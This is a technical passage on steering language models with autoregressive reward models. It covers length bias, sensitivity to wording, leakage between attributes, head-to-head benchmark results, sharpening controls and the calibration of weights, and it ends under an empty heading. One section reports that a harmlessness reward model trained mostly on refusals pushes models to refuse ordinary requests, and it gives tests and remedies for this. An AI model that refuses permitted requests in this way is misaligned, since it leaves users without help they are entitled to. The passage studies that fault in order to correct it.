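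An ARM can't use such a correction without losing its token rewards. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) identifies the same obstacle in route planning, where summed log-probabilities favor short routes. It divides the sum by a power of the length and notes that the result is no longer the log-probability of a normalized distribution. This is harmless for a model that only has to rank finished routes.

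It is better to correct an ARM's length bias in the training data. A developer can select pairs so that the longer response wins about as often as the shorter one, and the differences in length are similar in both cases. Length then doesn't predict the label, so an ARM that relies on it will rank many pairs incorrectly. If a reward model supplies the labels, it should depend on length as little as possible. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a trajectory-level model with two output heads, one trained to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. The second head's correlation with length fell to near zero, and the head kept most of its accuracy.

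Length can also raise a reward. *LaSeR* (2025) tracked the log-ratio between a trained reasoning model and its reference model through 32 solutions to one competition problem, and the accumulated reward rose with the number of tokens in all 32. Subtracting the reference model's log-probability cancels the usual penalty for each token, so a token adds to the total whenever the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does. An ARM has no reference model and starts out biased against length, but training on helpfulness labels that favor long answers could overcorrect this bias, so its direction has to be measured for each attribute.

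Held-out preference pairs may not be enough to detect length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews work by Park and colleagues (2024), in which the reward learned by DPO correlated only weakly with length on preference data but substantially on text that the trained model wrote. Even with an explicit length penalty, length explained 19% to 37% of the reward's variance on such text in 11 of 12 settings. A developer should therefore check both kinds of text. On held-out pairs, they can compute accuracy separately for pairs with a longer winner and pairs with a shorter one. On text that the base model writes under the ARM's guidance, they can plot the total reward against the number of tokens.

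### When the reward follows wording

An ARM may also learn particular words instead of the attribute they express. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of reward model built on the same language models and trained with the same data and loss. One used a linear layer to return a single score, and the other used the log-probability of the response relative to a reference model.

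In a small controlled test, the preferred responses agreed with a statement ("yes", "sure") and the rejected ones disagreed ("no", "never"). Both kinds of model learned to rank these responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues then replaced the words with synonyms, such as "absolutely" and "nope". The model with the linear layer still ranked every pair correctly, but the log-probability model ranked only about 2% correctly, far below chance.

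Razin and colleagues' explanation is that a linear layer scores the network's internal representation of the text, in which "yes" and "absolutely" are similar. A log-probability depends on that representation and also on which token appears. The probabilities of all tokens at a position sum to 1, so raising "yes" takes probability from the alternatives, including those with the same meaning. In a simplified setting with one-token responses and fixed internal representations, they prove that training the log-probability model never changes the difference in reward between two tokens that are absent from the training data. Its accuracy on such tokens therefore stays at 50%.

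The effect was weaker on real preference data. Six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and the evaluation measured the share of test pairs that each kind of reward ranked correctly.

| Test pairs | Linear layer | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

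These log-probability rewards include a reference model, unlike an ARM's, but the gap remained when Razin and colleagues removed the reference model. The training set is small, and more data would cover more of the ways to phrase a good answer. The last row also shows that the log-probability models did better than the models with a linear layer on math and code after training on chat. But after training on math problems, the log-probability models scored only 51.5% on differently worded math, while the models with a linear layer scored 98.8%.

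*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, tests one reward taken from a DPO-trained model, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. That reward averages 55.4, compared with 61.9 to 70.0 for four trajectory-level reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. This comparison is weaker evidence because the models also differ in their training data.

An ARM is somewhat sensitive to wording because it gives a reward for each token. This matters most when the base model phrases things differently from the training responses, as a newer or much larger model might. The developer can check for this by rewording the held-out pairs and measuring accuracy again. Razin and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to keep the meaning of each response but share as few words as possible with the original. They read 40 of the results and found 39 valid. If accuracy drops sharply, the developer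 can add reworded copies to the training data, or pairs that the intended base model wrote.

High accuracy on complete responses doesn't guarantee useful token rewards. Razin and colleagues also trained a log-probability model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The model ranked 99.3% of held-out pairs correctly but didn't write a valid cycle for any graph in the training or test set. This supports their argument that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to produce them. An ARM used for steering could similarly recognize a good finished answer but give no useful guidance on how to start one.

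### When harmlessness becomes refusal

If most safe responses in the data are refusals, a harmlessness ARM can fit its labels by rewarding refusal itself. The responses to dangerous questions in PKU-SafeRLHF-10K make this easy. Lin and colleagues give an example in which a user wants to commit insurance fraud and their jointly trained model steers a base model with all the weight on harmlessness. The answer rejects the request and suggests legal ways to save on insurance. That response is appropriate, but training on these data does little to make the ARM treat an ordinary question differently.

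Length makes the problem harder to notice. If a refusal has 30 tokens, a harmful answer has 150, and every token has a log-probability of −1, an untrained ARM scores the refusal 120 higher. It ranks the pair correctly without having learned anything about harm. A developer should therefore measure the starting model's accuracy on each attribute before training and count only the improvement.

To test whether an ARM rewards refusal as a proxy for harmlessness, one can use it to score two responses to each of several ordinary questions: a direct answer and a refusal of about the same length. Neither response is harmful, so their harmlessness rewards should be close. A large gap in favor of the refusal means the ARM will push the base model to refuse harmless requests.

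Token rewards show where the gap arises, but they are hard to interpret directly because a rare word gets a low reward under any language model. Subtracting the starting model's log-probability for the same token gives the change due to training. If most of this change is on openings such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and little is on dangerous details later in the response, the ARM has mainly learned to refuse.

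The remedy is to add pairs in which refusing brings no advantage. For two equally harmless responses, the developer can use the average of the losses for the two possible labels:

$$\ell_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\beta_r\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\beta_r\Delta)$$

This is lowest at $\Delta = 0$, so it teaches the ARM to treat the two responses alike. Pairs that compare a plain refusal with one that offers a safe alternative are also useful. In the classroom example, the refusal with an alternative scored higher on both harmlessness and helpfulness, so a good harmlessness ARM should prefer it.

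### When one attribute's labels contain another

Labels for one attribute may also reflect others. A person who judges helpfulness may mark down a dangerous answer, and a reward model used to label humor may simply give friendly text higher scores. The ARM learns whatever the labels contain, so a user who raises the weight on humor may get friendlier answers without more jokes.

Clear instructions can prevent some of this. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the helpfulness of steered responses, they told it to ignore legality, ethics and harm entirely, and to prefer a helpful answer to a refusal even when the question was harmful. When it graded harmlessness, they told it to ignore helpfulness. They adapted these prompts from evaluation prompts by Dai and colleagues (2024), but similar ones would suit a model that labels training data.

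An ARM can have high overall accuracy even if it has partly learned another attribute, because the labels for different attributes often agree. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness favor the same response in 70% of pairs. A helpfulness ARM that ranks 85% of those pairs correctly, but only 45% of the rest, has an overall accuracy of 73%, even though it ranks the more harmless response higher in 55% of the pairs where the two attributes conflict.

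To check that each ARM has learned its own attribute, developers can test it against the labels of every attribute and report the pairs with conflicting labels separately. On those pairs, the ARM should score well above 50% on its own labels and equally far below 50% on the other attribute's. If it doesn't, the developer should read a sample of the conflicting pairs before changing any training settings. If the labels are wrong, changing the learning rate or training scale won't help, and joint training would learn from the same labels.

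## Testing each reward model alone before combining

An ARM can rank finished responses well but still guide generation badly. A direct test lets one ARM steer a base model without any other reward, then compares the text with other methods' answers to the same prompts. Faults are easier to find this way than after several ARMs act on the same distribution. The single-preference experiments by Xu and colleagues are a good template, with a few additional comparisons.

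### Head-to-head results on HH-RLHF

The base model was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Khanov and colleagues had fine-tuned on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF. Xu and colleagues started both the ARM and a DPO baseline from this checkpoint and trained each for one epoch. They generated answers of up to 128 tokens to 300 random test prompts, with an exponent of 1 on the ARM's probabilities. GPT-4 scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 10 on a mix of qualities, including helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and level of detail.

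The other baselines were ARGS, Transfer Q and CARDS. CARDS generates short segments of text and uses a trajectory-level reward model to decide which to keep. The score in the table counts a tie as half a win.

| GenARM against | Win | Tie | Loss | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% | 46.0–56.9% |
| ARGS | 65.3% | 8.2% | 26.4% | 69.4% | 64.5–74.4% |
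| Transfer Q | 66.2% | 5.9% | 27.9% | 69.2% | 64.1–74.2% |
| CARDS | 54.7% | 5.2% | 40.1% | 57.3% | 51.8–62.7% |

The intervals follow from the number of prompts. If $W$ and $T$ are the shares of wins and ties and $m = W + T/2$ is the score, the standard error for $n$ prompts is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{W + T/4 - m^2}{n}}$$

which is between 2.5 and 2.8 percentage points here. The leads over ARGS and Transfer Q are far larger than that. The lead over CARDS also holds up, though its true size could be as little as two points. The comparison with DPO is a draw, and it would take about 4,300 prompts to tell a score of 51.4% from 50%. The interval leaves room for a real difference of several points in either direction.

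Xu and colleagues report much smaller margins of at most 0.6 points. These look like the spread across three gradings of the same answers. For example, ARGS's win rate against DPO is 24.44 ± 0.19, which is what 73, 73 and 74 wins out of 300 would give. Such margins would measure how consistent the judge is, but not how much the results depend on the choice of prompts. Neither kind of margin covers chance differences between training runs.

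*LLMdoctor* (Shen, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same four comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge. GenARM scores 52.3% against DPO, 70.5% against ARGS, 70.0% against Transfer Q and 58.4% against CARDS. The two papers' results probably share many prompts and answers, so this is weaker confirmation than a fresh test would be. GenARM's loss rates in the two papers differ by at most 0.4 points in each comparison, while two fresh samples of 300 prompts would typically differ by about three points.

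None of these comparisons includes the unsteered base model, so they don't prove that steering helped. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, ran ARGS and Transfer Q on Qwen3-1.7B with 100 general prompts and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The unsteered model averaged 1.81, Transfer Q −2.94 and ARGS −9.57, so a method could easily beat ARGS on these prompts and still score below the unsteered model. GenARM's draw with DPO is better evidence, because DPO normally improves a model on the preferences it learned from, but a developer should still add the base model to the test.

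### Generation time

Xu and colleagues timed GenARM and other methods generating 128 tokens on a single NVIDIA RTX A6000 GPU. GenARM took 7.28 seconds, ARGS 7.74, CARDS 87.09, and Transfer Q 130.53. GenARM was about 12 times as fast as CARDS and 18 times as fast as Transfer Q, though its lead over CARDS in quality is modest.

They give no time for the base model alone, but an ARM of the same size probably accounts for about half of the 7.28 seconds. A smaller guide adds much less time. Chen and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter guide increased the time from 1.2 to 1.4 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, and from 3.9 to 4.2 seconds for a 27.5-billion-parameter one.

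### Steering a model ten times as large

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues trained an ARM from the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on UltraFeedback and used it to steer Tulu 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. These base models had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. A DPO-trained version of each was available for comparison.

The test used the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. For each prompt, a judge compares the model's answer with one from a reference model, here the unsteered 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers were equally long.

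The ARM improved the base model at every size, which is the comparison missing from the HH-RLHF test. The steered 7-billion-parameter model beat its DPO-trained counterpart, and the 13-billion-parameter one nearly matched its own. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the usual summary is the share of DPO's improvement that steering recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{DPO} - \text{base}}$$

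On both win rates, the steered model recovered over 70% of the gap between the base model and the DPO version, although its large base model had no preference training. If the base model won 60% of comparisons and the DPO version 80%, a share of 70% would mean that the steered model won 74%. The share is sensitive to noise. With a 20-point gap, a 3-point error in the steered model's win rate changes the share by 15 percentage points.

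The share of the gap that steering recovers also depends on the reference model. With GPT-4 as the reference, steering recovered just over 60% of the gap on the length-controlled win rate and 50% on the raw one. Best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model beat both GenARM and the DPO-trained 70-billion-parameter model on the length-controlled rate, but GenARM still did better than best-of-16 on the raw rate.

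Xu and colleagues attribute the result to the length-controlled measure, which they say favors best-of-16 because its answers are much shorter than GPT-4's. That is plausible, but raw win rates tend to favor long answers, so length could also explain GenARM's lead in raw win rate. When the judge compared the two methods directly, GenARM won on both measures at all three sizes. It also needs only one response from the base model instead of 16, so it is still the better choice for a very large base model unless short answers are a priority.

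For this test, Xu and colleagues had to lower ARGS's reward weight to 0.4, because the weight of 1.5 that worked on HH-RLHF produced gibberish. An ARM's exponent may also need adjusting when the answers get longer.

A small guide doesn't have to limit a large model to its own level, although Shen and colleagues object that the large model ends up imitating the small one under this kind of guidance. The product rule gives the guide complete control only when the exponent is very large, and at 1 both models count equally. Shen and colleagues' own method also uses the product rule, with a 7-billion-parameter guide trained differently. With the 70-billion-parameter base model, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 82.5%, against 82.0% for DPO.

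A model trained with the autoregressive reward model (ARM) loss can write respectable answers by itself, but Xu and colleagues don't report how well theirs does. If it scored as well alone as the 70-billion-parameter model does when steered by it, the large model would be adding nothing to the score.

### Separating learned preference from sharpening

An ARM starts as a language model, and multiplying two language models' probabilities changes the text even if neither has learned a preference. Suppose the base model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and an untrained ARM gives them the same probabilities. With an exponent of 1, the product rule squares these numbers and renormalizes them to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so the most likely token gains probability and the least likely one almost disappears.

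This sharpening is the same as sampling at a lower temperature, because a temperature of $T$ raises every next-token probability to the power of $1/T$. If the guide is a copy of the base model and the exponent is $w$, the equivalent temperature is $1/(1+w)$. In the HH-RLHF experiment, the ARM and the base model came from the same checkpoint and the exponent was 1, so before any training the steered model would have been the base model at a temperature of 0.5.

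Sharpening can even hide what the ARM has learned. Suppose training raises the ARM's probability for the second token from 0.3 to 0.4 and lowers its probability for the first from 0.6 to 0.5. The product rule then gives 0.70, 0.28 and 0.02. The second token is now slightly less likely than under the base model, even though training raised its probability in the ARM. The real effect of training is the increase from 0.20 with the untrained guide to 0.28.

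The effect of sharpening on quality varies too much to estimate in advance. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) sharpened three models by lowering their temperature, without any reward. On AlpacaEval 2, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct's score rose from 14.82 to 18.15, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 7.05 to 5.29. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Phi's success rate rose from 21.3% to 58.5%.

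In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) fine-tuned models to match a sharpened distribution over whole responses. They also found gains that were noisy and specific to certain models and tasks, so a developer has to measure the effect for their own base model and prompts.

| Run | Compare it with | A difference indicates |
|---|---|---|
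| Untrained starting model as guide | Base model alone | Sharpening, or the effect of mixing two models |
| Trained ARM as guide | Untrained guide, same exponent | Learned preference |
| Trained ARM as guide | ARM writing alone | The base model's contribution |

Running the control with an untrained guide takes little extra work. If the developer trained the ARM with LoRA, switching off the adapter restores the untrained model. If the guide started from the base model, sampling the base model at the equivalent temperature gives the same distribution without a second model. If the base model is larger than the guide, the control has to use the untrained guide, because the two models' distributions differ. The control should also cover every exponent in the test, since a higher exponent sharpens the distribution more.

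Neither Xu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues report a run with an untrained guide. On HH-RLHF, Shen and colleagues' method scored 93.0% against greedy decoding, which always takes the base model's most likely token, and 91.3% against ordinary top-p sampling. Greedy decoding is the extreme case of sharpening, so these scores are indirect evidence that sharpening did little for this base model.

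The same method scored only 62.1% against GenARM. If the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, GenARM would score about 89% against greedy decoding. Most of GenARM's improvement on HH-RLHF therefore probably comes from its training, although greedy decoding is an imperfect stand-in because it tends to produce repetitive text.

Sharpening may also explain some of an ARM's side effects. Shen and colleagues found that GenARM's answers were less diverse than those of ARGS, and an untrained guide would reduce diversity as well. If the control shows that sharpening does harm, the developer can divide the ARM's probabilities by those of its starting model $\pi_0$:

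$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{\pi_r(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{w}$$

Dividing the ARM's token probabilities by those of its untuned version ensures that an untrained ARM has no effect. Xu and colleagues mention earlier methods that steer in this way, using the difference between a small tuned model and its untuned version. The division requires one more model pass per token. The ratio also needs its own test, because it is not the reward that the ARM's training fitted to the labels.

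### Vision-language models

Chen and colleagues trained their TinyLLaVA guide to make models describe images more accurately, using preference pairs that required no human labels. The target model answered a question about an image and about several altered copies of it, with changes such as cropping or higher contrast. It then merged its answers about the copies into one preferred response, and its answer about the original image became the rejected response. GPT-4o preferred the merged answer in 97.3% of cases on one source dataset and 85.1% on the other.

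The table shows scores without and with the guide. CHAIR is the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image, so lower is better. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about which objects are present, and MM-Vet tests a mixture of skills.

| Base model | CHAIR | POPE | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8 → 20.3 | 85.9 → 91.7 | 30.5 → 39.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.3 → 23.5 | 85.9 → 92.6 | 35.4 → 42.3 |
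| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.1 → 10.5 | 91.3 → 96.1 | 61.8 → 65.0 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-27.5B | 41.3 → 12.5 | 88.8 → 94.7 | 52.8 → 57.3 |

The drop in invented objects is large and consistent. The standard error is about 2 points on CHAIR, which uses 500 images, and under half a point on POPE, which uses 8,440 questions. MM-Vet has only 128 tasks by the paper's count, so its standard error could be around 4 points, which makes the gain of 3.2 on Qwen uncertain. SeVa, a method that applies DPO to the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA itself, scored 20.5 on CHAIR and 37.2 on MM-Vet, too close to the steered model's scores to tell which is better. The steered model was clearly better only on POPE, where SeVa scored 86.7. The guide did not change the two LLaVA models' scores on MM-Vet's math questions, which stayed at 7.7 and 24.8.

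The main gains in the abstract use two different measures. The 8.6% gain on MM-Vet is a difference in points, while the 6.7% gain on POPE is relative to the starting score and corresponds to 5.8 points.

Sharpening can't explain these results, because Chen and colleagues always pick the most likely token, and squaring a distribution doesn't change which token that is. The control is still worth running because the guide is a different model from the base, so even an untrained TinyLLaVA could change which token is picked.

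Caption length needs checking too, since a shorter caption has fewer chances to mention something that isn't in the image. An ARM is initially biased toward short text, but the merged answers in its training data are probably longer than the originals, so it is hard to predict whether captions will get shorter or longer.

To choose the exponent, Chen and colleagues tried a range of values on the smaller LLaVA. The MM-Vet score rose from 30.3 at zero to 39.0 at 0.6 and then fell. Trying a range of exponents is a useful test for any single ARM, since the score should start at the base model's level and improve as the exponent grows, at least up to a point. Anyone reimplementing the method should use the product rule from the main text. A table in the appendix gives a different formula, in which the output would depend only on the guide at a weight of zero, which doesn't fit the score of 30.3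 there.

The program can use a guide whose tokenizer differs from the base model's. At each step, it turns the guide's most likely tokens into text, encodes that text with the base model's tokenizer, and transfers the probabilities. The transfer is only approximate when one guide token becomes several base-model tokens.

### Newer base models and longer answers

Qwen2.5-VL is the only base model steered by ARMs in these tests that dates from 2025. The text-only models, LLaMA and Tulu 2, came out in 2023, and Shen and colleagues still used them in January 2026. A newer model has usually had extensive preference training already, so an ARM trained on old labels may improve it less and could make it worse.

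Hu and colleagues tested steering on Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 with a prefix value function instead of an ARM. They steered only where the base model was uncertain about the next token, and compared this with steering at random positions. Steering 20% to 80% of the tokens gave the best balance of quality and computation, and steering more often could do harm. One could try the same schedule with an ARM, applying the product rule only when the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution exceeds a threshold.

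The HH-RLHF tests also leave out long responses. Their answers stopped at 128 tokens, so good results there are little evidence of how well an ARM guides an answer of a thousand. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that token-by-token guidance becomes unreliable over long responses, because it gets harder to tell which tokens deserve credit for the outcome. A developer should run the single-ARM test at the length users will see, and score the beginning and end of each answer separately to find out whether the guidance weakens.

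## Combining the reward models and setting their weights

Once each ARM steers generation well on its own, combining them adds only one exponent per attribute to the decoding rule. Choosing the exponents is harder, because the same exponent can give strong guidance with one ARM and almost none with another.

### The product rule for several attributes

Xu and colleagues start from a weighted sum of rewards. A user gives each attribute $i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, and the goal becomes

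$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_i \alpha_i\, r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

This is the problem for a single reward with $\sum_i \alpha_i r_i$ in place of $r$, so it has the same closed form. Each reward is a log-probability, $r_i = \log \pi_i(y \mid x)$, and the exponential turns the weighted sum into a product:

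$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i/\beta}$$

Applying the same multiplication to each next token, and leaving out the lookahead factor, gives the product rule for several attributes:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \prod_i \pi_i(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{w_i}, \qquad w_i = \alpha_i/\beta$$

The ratios between the exponents $w_i$ set the balance between attributes, and the sum of the exponents sets the total strength of the guidance. If the preference vector sums to one, the exponents sum to $1/\beta$.

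The derivation doesn't require the weights to sum to one, because the ARM formula includes the base model as a separate factor, which counts once whatever the other exponents are. The weights must sum to one when the models being multiplied are themselves tuned versions of a reference model, as in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), so that the reference model counts exactly once.

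In a program, the rule becomes a short loop:

1. Give the prompt to the base model and to every ARM, each in the prompt format it learned from.
2. Compute the log-probability of every possible next token under each model.
3. Keep only the tokens that the base model finds reasonably likely.
4. Give each remaining token $v$ the score $s(v) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(v) + \sum_i w_i \log \pi_i(v)$.
5. Divide the scores by the sampling temperature, convert them to probabilities with a softmax, and sample one token.
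6. Append the token to every model's text. Stop if it is the end-of-sequence token or the response has reached its maximum length, and otherwise go back to step 2.

The third step comes from *DExperts* (2021), an earlier method that steers a language model with other language models. This step keeps only the base model's top-k or top-p tokens before combining, so the guidance can't bring back tokens from the unreliable tail of the distribution.

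Generating each token requires one pass through each model. Liang and colleagues can run their models as a single batch because the models all share one network. Generating a token then takes about as long as a single pass, though memory and computation still grow with the number of models. ARMs that share a starting model and differ only in their LoRA adapters could run the same way if the software supports several adapters in one batch.

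### One step by hand

Suppose the prompt asks for something risky and the response can begin with only one of three tokens. The table lists the helpfulness exponent first and the harmlessness exponent second.

| | "Sure" | "I" | "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Helpfulness ARM | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Harmlessness ARM | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Steered with (1, 0) | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
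| Steered with (0.5, 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Steered with (0, 1) | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Steered with (0.5, 2.5) | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Steered with (0, 5) | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

With equal exponents of 0.5, "Sure" gets $0.6 \times 0.7^{0.5} \times 0.1^{0.5} = 0.159$. The same calculation gives 0.073 for "I" and 0.024 for "Sorry". Dividing each value by their total, 0.257, gives the probabilities in the table.

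With the "balanced" setting, the two ARMs have opposite and nearly equal effects, so they almost cancel out and the combined model behaves almost the same as the base model. For example, it still tends to open with "Sure".

Putting all the weight on harmlessness doesn't make refusal the most likely outcome either. At (0, 1), the ARM's six-to-one ratio in favor of "Sorry" exactly offsets the base model's six-to-one ratio in favor of "Sure", so the two are equally likely. No preference vector whose exponents sum to one makes "Sorry" more likely than "Sure" here. Larger exponents are necessary, and at 5 the probability of "Sorry" is 91%.

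The cutoff in the third step of the loop can undo this. A top-p cutoff of 0.9 keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9, which here is "Sure" and "I". With exponents of (0, 5), "I" then gets 99%. That works if the base model goes on to write "I can't help with that", but a tight cutoff can remove every opening that the harmlessness ARM favors. Developers should test risky prompts to check that the cutoff doesn't remove refusals.

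### Equal weights and unequal influence

Liang and colleagues argue that rewards differ so much in scale, distribution and calibration that weights on them are an unreliable way to control a trade-off. For ARMs, the training scale $\beta_r$ is one obvious source of the problem. Suppose, as an ideal case, that training fits the labels for attribute $i$ perfectly. Then $\beta_{r,i} \log \pi_i$ equals the Bradley-Terry reward $r_i^{\text{BT}}$ up to a constant for each prompt, and the contribution of the ARM to a response's score is

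$$w_i \log \pi_i(y \mid x) = \frac{w_i}{\beta_{r,i}}\, r_i^{\text{BT}}(x,y) + \text{constant}$$

Xu and colleagues used a scale of 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness, so an exponent of 1 multiplies the helpfulness reward by 2 and the harmlessness reward by 100. If two responses differ in reward by 1 on an attribute, a perfectly fitted ARM with an exponent of 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^1$, or about 2.7, for helpfulness and by $e^{50}$ for harmlessness. For equal reward gaps to have equal influence, the harmlessness exponent would have to be a fiftieth of the helpfulness exponent.

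In the actual experiment, Xu and colleagues went the other way. They kept

$$w_{\text{helpful}} + 0.2\, w_{\text{harmless}} = 1$$

and varied the helpfulness exponent from 0 to 1, so the harmlessness exponent ranged up to 5. The likely reason for the larger harmlessness exponents is that one pass over the data leaves an ARM far short of a perfect fit when the scale is small. The derivation is therefore a reason to distrust equal weights, but it is a poor formula for setting them.

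The total strength also changes along this line, from 1 at the helpful end to 5 at the harmless end. In the three-token example, the line passes through (1, 0), (0.5, 2.5) and (0, 5), which give "Sorry" probabilities of 2%, 52% and 91%. A user who asks for more harmlessness also gets stronger steering and text further from the base model's, so a difference in quality between the two ends may come from the total strength rather than the balance.

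Training every ARM with the same scale $\beta_r$, as Lin and colleagues did for their baseline, doesn't solve the problem. If labelers agree almost perfectly on which of two answers is more dangerous but hardly at all on which is funnier, the harmlessness rewards will still have much larger gaps than the humor rewards.

### Calibrating the exponents

Some attributes may not need a weight. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, studied a form of DPO that trains one model per weight. Before training, they measured the conflict rate, the share of response pairs in which two attributes favor different responses. On HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness conflicted in 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both at every weight they tried. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77.4% of pairs, and gains in one came at the expense of the other. They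 argue that an adjustable weight between helpfulness and correctness would offer a false choice.

The conflict rate was less reliable on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 supplied the ratings. The attributes conflicted in only 16% to 19% of pairs, yet every trained model got worse on the second attribute. Much of this decline came from very long and repetitive answers. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the text again with repetition control, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. They can't say whether the answers improved or the scoring model simply penalizes repetition, but either way the apparent conflict was partly a side effect of decoding. Computing the conflict rate for ARMs requires no extra labeling.

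When attributes compete, a developer could try to put their rewards on a common scale using statistics alone. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) reviews the usual ways to do this when choosing among finished samples. Ranks discard the size of the differences, rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 is sensitive to outliers, and z-scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) may not carry over to new data. Only the z-score fits the product rule directly, because dividing by a standard deviation just rescales the exponent. But the standard deviation of a summed log-probability also depends on length and wording, so it gives at best a starting value.

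It is safer to calibrate on what the exponents do to the text:

1. Collect a few hundred held-out prompts that resemble what users will ask, with both ordinary and risky questions, and choose a separate scoring model for each attribute.
2. Steer the base model with one ARM at a time, at exponents such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Record the attribute's score, the length, the share of responses with repeated phrases, and the perplexity (a measure of how unlikely a separate language model finds the text).
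3. Discard the exponents at which the text deteriorates. Among the rest, let $c_i$ be the smallest exponent that achieves most of the possible improvement, say 90%.
4. Convert a user's preference vector into exponents with $w_i = \alpha_i c_i$.
5. Generate text at about ten preference vectors between the extremes. If nearly all of the change happens in one part of the range, replace the formula with a table that maps each setting to exponents chosen by their measured scores.
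6. Repeat the test on new prompts.

The line that Xu and colleagues used is this conversion with $c_{\text{helpful}} = 1$ and $c_{\text{harmless}} = 5$.

Separate scoring models matter because a general judge may not distinguish the attributes well. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, had GPT-4o-mini rate responses for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for a pair of specialized models. With the GPT ratings, changing the weight on harmfulness seemed to make little difference to which responses their method selected.

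A calibration holds only under the conditions in which it was tested. Son and colleagues point out that weights tuned on validation prompts can fit poorly when users' prompts differ. Tsoi and Dönmez found that the same nominal weight behaved differently depending on which training data was kept and on the decoding settings. A new base model, a new temperature or a retrained ARM is therefore reason to repeat the calibration.

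### One ARM can veto a token

When the models' distributions are multiplied, a single factor near zero rules a token out. *Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with averaging the distributions. The product is the probability that all models would pick the same token at once, whereas averaging amounts to choosing a model at random and sampling from it. Averaging prevents one model from ruling a token out, but it can select a token that is likely under one model and very unlikely under the others, which must then continue from unfamiliar text.

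Suppose the harmlessness ARM in the example gives "Sure" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.1 and divides the rest between "I" and "Sorry" in the same proportion as before. With exponents of (0.5, 0.5), the probability of "Sure" falls from 0.62 to 0.05. This drop is hard for the helpfulness ARM to offset, because a log-probability has no lower limit but never exceeds 0. Even a probability close to 1 for "Sure" helps only to the extent that it lowers the probabilities of the other tokens. To cancel the drop, the helpfulness ARM would have to give both "I" and "Sorry" tiny probabilities too.

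A veto from a harmlessness ARM may be what the developer wants, but it is a fault when the ARM's low probability for a token has nothing to do with the attribute. A small ARM may give a very low probability to an unusual name, a line of code or a word in another language only because it is a weaker language model than the one it steers. Typical signs are missing technical terms, misspelled names and sudden switches to a more common phrase. To find the cause, a program can log every step at which the base model gives a token a probability above, say, 50% and the combined distribution gives it less than 5%, along with each ARM's contribution $w_i \log \pi_i$.

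One remedy is to set a floor on the ARM's probabilities. With a floor of 0.01, the probability of "Sure" in the example rises back to 0.33. The floor also makes it harder for the ARM to block tokens that should be blocked, so it suits humor or style better than harmlessness. Dividing the ARM's probabilities by the starting model's is more selective, because it cancels low values that were there before preference training. It can't correct a low probability that the training itself caused by mistake.

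### Too much total weight

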